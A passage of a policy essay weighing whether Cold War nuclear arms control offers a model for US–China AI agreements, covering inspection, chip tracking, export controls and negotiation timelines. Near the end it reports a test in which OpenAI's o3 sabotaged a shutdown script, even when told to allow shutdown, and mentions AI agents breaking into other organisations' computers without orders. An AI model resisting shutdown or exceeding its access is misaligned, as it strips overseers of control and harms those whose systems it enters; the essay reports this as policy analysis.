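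Scher and colleagues want to ban research because better algorithms would otherwise make their computing limits ineffective within a few years. The arithmetic supports their argument, but the whole agreement would depend on the research ban, which is the hardest commitment to check. Negotiators could instead lower the computing cap every year, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

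### What inspectors might learn

Inspectors with access to a data center could learn far more than whether a country is complying. An American officer at Votkinsk could measure a missile but not take it away, but anyone who copied an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, would have the most valuable part of the system and could run the model themselves. Inspectors might also learn a company's training methods, or find out which buildings do intelligence and military work. The transparency–security trade-off is therefore most severe in the places inspectors would most need to see.

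Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, adds that even dull records can be revealing. He considers a modest agreement under which each country would declare its large training runs in advance but remain free to carry them out. Logs of chip use would show how quickly a country could assemble computing power in a crisis, and where its bottlenecks were. A series of short reports might reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments. A rival could keep the reports and examine them years later with better AI, so a government would have to decide what to release without knowing what the rival might learn from it.

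He also warns that opponents of an agreement could demand protection against every imaginable form of cheating, so politicians would have to decide how much doubt to accept, as they did over the test ban. Timing matters more for AI than it did for most weapons. If inspectors discover a forbidden run after somebody has trained and copied the model, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning". To get a warning, inspectors would need to check runs in progress, which requires more access to the most sensitive computers.

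Engineers have proposed ways to limit what inspectors learn. The draft agreement would let inspectors examine code and data under supervision, on site or through secure systems that the technical body had approved. It would require a log of what they opened and forbid them to remove data from the site. Baker and colleagues would go further and automate most of the inspection. A device that both countries had examined would collect the data, a locked computer on site would analyse it, and ideally only the result would leave the site. Cryptographers can already prove some statements about a calculation without revealing the calculation.

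Daley argues that such systems need "filterability", meaning that the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected country can confirm what the other side collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Daley considers it unproven that anyone could do the same for a whole agreement while a government's intelligence service was trying to learn more.

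Both sides would also have to trust the equipment, and American companies design most of the best chips. In August 2025, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Banker, a White House official said the government was discussing changes to chips that would make them easier to track. A week earlier, Beijing had summoned Nvidia to discuss tracking and other suspected security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. The United States wanted to stop smuggling, but China would have the same worry about a chip that sent information to treaty inspectors. It would worry more if someone could also disable the chip remotely, which the draft agreement includes as an option.

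Baker and colleagues suggest chip designs that anyone can study, and scans to confirm that a finished chip matches its design. Nobody has yet shown how to scan large numbers of chips this way. Baker and colleagues would also require several parties to approve any order to shut chips down. The United States and China may find it easier to accept separate devices attached to existing chips, because they could build and inspect the devices together.

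Daley recommends testing such equipment jointly before governments settle their negotiating positions. An international group of seismologists did this for the detection of nuclear explosions, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests adopted many of its methods. The group's work took two decades, which is far too long for AI, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests to measure what each device detects, how fast it gives warning and what secrets it leaks. The first rounds could be run separately in each country or by unofficial groups.

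## Where the US–Soviet precedent fails for US–China AI relations

Monitoring is useless unless both governments want limits. Several conditions that helped make Washington and Moscow want limits are missing between Washington and Beijing, or are different for AI.

### The American lead

The Soviet Union accepted SALT only when it was near parity with the United States, a position China has not reached in AI. McGuire estimates that China lags by eight months, and he expects it to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. He thinks Beijing will refuse any limit that would stop it from trying to close the gap, because it believes it can succeed.

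In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) draw the opposite conclusion from the same gap. They argue that China wants AI arms control because rules would slow the United States while China caught up. Each view fits a different kind of limit. Beijing would object to a freeze at present levels, which would keep China behind, while Washington would object to a cap above the American level, which would let China catch up.

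SALT I dealt with unequal arsenals by letting the Soviet Union have more missile launchers and the United States more bombers and warheads. A similar trade would be harder in AI because the United States leads in both models and chips. But rivals need rough equality mainly to agree on caps, and the US–Soviet hotline and the test ban did not depend on it.

### Could one side win for good?

Both superpowers tried to escape mutual vulnerability and accepted it only when they found they could not. AI may not leave rivals mutually vulnerable. Daley considers it possible that a large enough lead would bring a lasting and decisive advantage. In that case, the leading country would have no reason to warn its rival about large training runs, since a warning would give the rival time to respond. He thinks mutual warning is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a monopoly and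 the harm from being surprised would outweigh the benefit of secrecy.

Nobody knows whether winning the AI race would bring a permanent advantage. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. The winner would still face a rival with nuclear missiles, unless AI helped it find or disarm them. Henry A. Kissinger lists the erosion of nuclear deterrence among the open questions about AI. The two governments' beliefs may matter more than the truth, because a government that expects a permanent winner will race even if it is wrong.

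Mutual vulnerability has been a difficult subject for the United States and China even with nuclear weapons. In *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China* (2022), Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that American officials should discuss it with Beijing.

### No Chinese equivalent of Cuba

McGuire argues that the Cuban missile crisis gave American and Soviet leaders "a visceral sense of responsibility to prevent global catastrophe", and that Chinese leaders have had no such experience. His claim that nuclear negotiations had achieved nothing substantial before the crisis is a little too strong, since both sides stopped nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 and had put a hotline in their draft treaties by July 1962. But the crisis clearly sped up the negotiations.

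Smaller scares have also led to agreements between Washington and Beijing. Their leaders' telephone line followed the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996, and the AI incident channel followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents. These agreements were modest, and China has sometimes left American calls unanswered. A larger AI accident might not encourage agreement as the Cuban missile crisis did. Kennedy and Khrushchev knew who had put the missiles in Cuba, whereas two governments facing a runaway AI system might spend the crisis arguing over whose it was.

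### Why China refuses nuclear limits

China has stayed out of nuclear arms control mainly on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones and that Washington and Moscow have a special responsibility to go first (Panda 2020, *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control*). More recently, Chinese officials have said that China and the United States should stabilize their political relationship before they take on nuclear issues (Zhao 2024, *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*).

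These reasons reflect an old suspicion in China that arms control is a trap set by the stronger side. After its first nuclear test in 1964, China called the previous year's test ban treaty a "big fraud" meant to preserve a monopoly, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* Hiim and Trøan found the same view in a decade of Chinese writing (*China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, 2021). The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese text, calls arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Some Chinese military strategists also think that the Soviet Union's concessions in arms talks contributed to its decline.

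American officials have sometimes confirmed these fears. In 2020, while trying to persuade China to join talks, President Trump's arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, said the United States knew how to win arms races and "spend the adversary into oblivion".

Secrecy protects a small arsenal. If an enemy knew where China's missiles were, it could destroy most of them in a first strike and rely on missile defenses to stop the rest. Nikita Khrushchev had a similar reason for refusing the Open Skies proposal in 1955, when the Soviet Union was the weaker side. Soviet leaders accepted satellite monitoring later, when they had more missiles and could no longer hide them, so China might also become more open as it grows stronger.

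Zhao's *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that China will pursue nuclear arms control. By American estimates, China has almost tripled its warhead stockpile since 2019. Its leaders think a larger arsenal makes Washington treat them as equals, and they see Trump's caution over Taiwan as proof. Xi Jinping's purges have also hit the Rocket Force, which operates most of China's nuclear missiles, and frightened generals are unlikely to propose anything as risky as arms control.

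Secrecy also has drawbacks for China. The DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and China does not reveal how many have a nuclear role. American experts therefore often assume that most do, which strengthens the case in Washington for more American weapons. Zhao suggests starting with talks on what would convince each side that the other won't use nuclear weapons first. Limits on short-range systems in Asia could follow.

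China's public position on AI is more forthcoming. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and in November its white paper on arms control included a chapter on space, cyberspace and AI for the first time. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, expects Beijing to take a more active part in arms control as a result. Zhao finds, as do Hiim and Trøan, that China resists demands from Washington alone but has more trouble ignoring a wider group, such as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. However, China gives up little by proposing global rules, and it has not said what access it would give inspectors.

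In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Sun expects secrecy, verification problems and a lack of trust to hinder cooperation wherever AI involves nuclear weapons. He still thinks both countries have good reason to try.

Chinese experts also disagree about what such talks should cover. Brookings' *Chinese Perspectives on Strategic Stability Engagement with the United States* describes one school that, like American theorists, wants to reduce the incentives to launch a nuclear attack or build more weapons. Another school, widely influential among foreign policy practitioners, treats nuclear weapons as one factor among many in the whole relationship. Chinese diplomats complained about chips at the 2024 talks on AI safety, perhaps because they considered chips part of the subject, but Americans saw the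 complaints as an attempt to change it.

### Private companies and open models

Governments built and owned the nuclear weapons they agreed to limit, whereas private companies lead in AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that strict safety rules could also shrink the United States' lead, so Washington has a reason to regulate the companies lightly. But governments can regulate private firms when they want to, as the United States already does with export controls that restrict whom chip companies may supply.

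Open models are a harder problem because anyone can copy a model's weights once a company publishes them, and no agreement between Washington and Beijing can recall the copies. Kissinger argued in 2023 that the United States and China were the only countries able to train the most advanced systems, which gave them a brief chance to set rules together. The United States and the Soviet Union used a similar position to promote the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

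The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly required the superpowers to do what they already wanted, since both saw the spread of the bomb to other countries as a threat. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, compete by giving models away. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap open model in January 2025, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day. A joint ban on open models would therefore hurt China more than the United States. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports that Chinese developers already fear Washington will restrict their open models.

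### A technology that is not a weapon

Dodge and Hochberg think AI arms control rests on a "category error". A missile is a weapon that inspectors can count, while a single AI model may draft a legal brief in the morning, write fraudulent emails at noon and help design a protein in the evening. Nothing an inspector could see would change during the day. They conclude that computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity are all unsuited to inspections or ceilings. (By their own account, an AI model wrote most of this part of their paper.)

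They are right that nobody can classify a general-purpose model as civilian or military by looking at it. But they recommend strict control of cloud computing and chips, including chips already in use. To enforce it, American officials would have to know where the chips are and who is using them, which treaty inspectors would also need to know. So if chips are too hard to track for a treaty, the same is true for export controls, although Washington can impose those without Chinese consent.

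Like AI, nuclear technology has civilian uses, and governments limited the material instead of the science. Dodge and Hochberg reply that Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, sometimes helped countries build weapons. That is a good argument against sharing AI technology as part of a safety agreement, but a weaker one against a limit that involves no sharing.

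Skeptics of an AI agreement also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that this danger is real. But the Soviet Union kept to the limits on missile silos, which American satellites could count, and the United States broke the 1922 naval limits with two aircraft carriers. How easily the other side could see violations has been a better guide to compliance than the type of government.

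### Chips as a lever

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the rule works:

1. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries.
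2. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
3. Chips already installed abroad can also need authorization if their owner begins renting them to such a company.
4. Shipments of certain advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence too.

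The rule could hurt China badly, depending on how strictly Washington enforces it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centers abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

During the Cold War, neither superpower could slow the other's nuclear programme by cutting off supplies because, as McGuire notes, they never helped each other build nuclear weapons. Washington can cut off China's supply of AI chips, so Beijing may see a safety proposal that limits computing power as another way to hold it back. The US Treasury secretary has spoken for the American side on the AI dialogue, and the Treasury also directed the writing of the chip export rule, together with the National Security Council,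 according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

China also has leverage, because it produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in semiconductors. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that on 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027. Until the new rule, the two governments had an unspoken bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals.

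Mutual dependence could help an AI agreement, because each side has something the other wants. The United States might relax some chip controls in return for limits on how China uses the chips. A similar exchange led the Soviet Union to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. But this offer gives Beijing no incentive to accept limits if Washington will tighten the controls whatever China does about safety.

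US leverage will also weaken as China learns to make better chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that control over key supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. Shares in China's largest chipmaker rose as much as 9 percent the day after the announcement, as investors bet that Chinese companies would buy more chips at home.

### Thirty months

SALT I took 30 months, from the first session in November 1969 to the signing in May 1972. McGuire writes that AI models are doubling in capability every four months. One common measure is the time horizon published by METR, the group that examined the Hugging Face break-in. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, then in 30 months it grows by a factor of

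2^(30/4) = 2^7.5 ≈ 181.

If a model could handle a one-hour task when talks opened, its successor would be able to handle more than four weeks of full-time work by the time they ended. Smaller agreements took much less time. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, included in the table, took a year of diplomacy, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

| Agreement | Period counted | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
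|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 6 months from the American working paper | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Incidents at Sea | 7 months from the first session | 3.4 times | 2 times |
| INF | 9 months from the Soviet offer of a separate treaty | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| US–China statement on nuclear decisions | 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| SALT I | 30 months from the first session | 181 times | 20 times |

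The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but about seven months since 2019. METR also warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Multiplying 16 hours by 181 gives almost a year and a half of one person's work, far beyond anything METR has tested. A model that succeeds only half the time is also too unreliable for many purposes, and a model's danger does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can handle.

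Even at the slower rate, the technology would be very different by the end of a 30-month negotiation. SALT had this problem too, because the United States began deploying missiles with several warheads seven months after the talks opened.

Negotiators could save time by agreeing first on a narrow rule and a way to revise it. For example, a standing group of engineers might adjust a computing threshold every few months without a new treaty. However, the short periods in the table somewhat understate how long the US–Soviet agreements took. Talks on missiles in Europe had begun in 1981, and diplomats had discussed a hotline for years before 1963, so the quick final rounds relied on earlier work. American and Chinese officials have done much less such preparatory work on AI.

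### Where AI may be easier

Unlike missiles, which stay in their silos until someone launches them, AI agents have already broken into other organizations' computers without orders. Dodge and Hochberg describe an earlier laboratory test, from May 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged, in 79 of 100 runs, a script meant to shut it down. When the testers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven runs. The test was artificial, but an AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm the country that built it as much as its rival.

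Both governments could therefore want to prevent the same accident, wherever it began. The superpowers had a similar interest in keeping nuclear weapons away from terrorists and rogue officers. According to Kissinger, they told each other how they secured their arsenals, because a bomb stolen from one could threaten the other. McGuire, who expects little good faith from Beijing, accepts that both countries would suffer if a terrorist group used AI to make a biological weapon, and that preventing this will eventually require cooperation.

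A common danger does not guarantee restraint. Each government may trust its own engineers to keep AI under control and worry more about what the other would do with a lead. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, without trust or good communication both sides fear falling behind and so invest faster. But governments can change their minds about the danger. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Nineteen months later, the same administration agreed to the incident channel.

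An AI agreement could also ban something neither country has built yet, so neither army would have to scrap weapons it wanted to keep, as the Soviet army had to under the INF Treaty. The ABM Treaty was easier to accept because it mainly banned nationwide defenses that neither side had or could make work.

AI's commercial value makes it harder to limit than missiles. The superpowers could save money by limiting their arsenals, but a broad limit on AI would reduce companies' sales and slow economic growth in both countries, so investors as well as generals would oppose it. A limit on systems that their developers cannot reliably control would cost much less, since few customers want to buy a system that does not reliably follow instructions.
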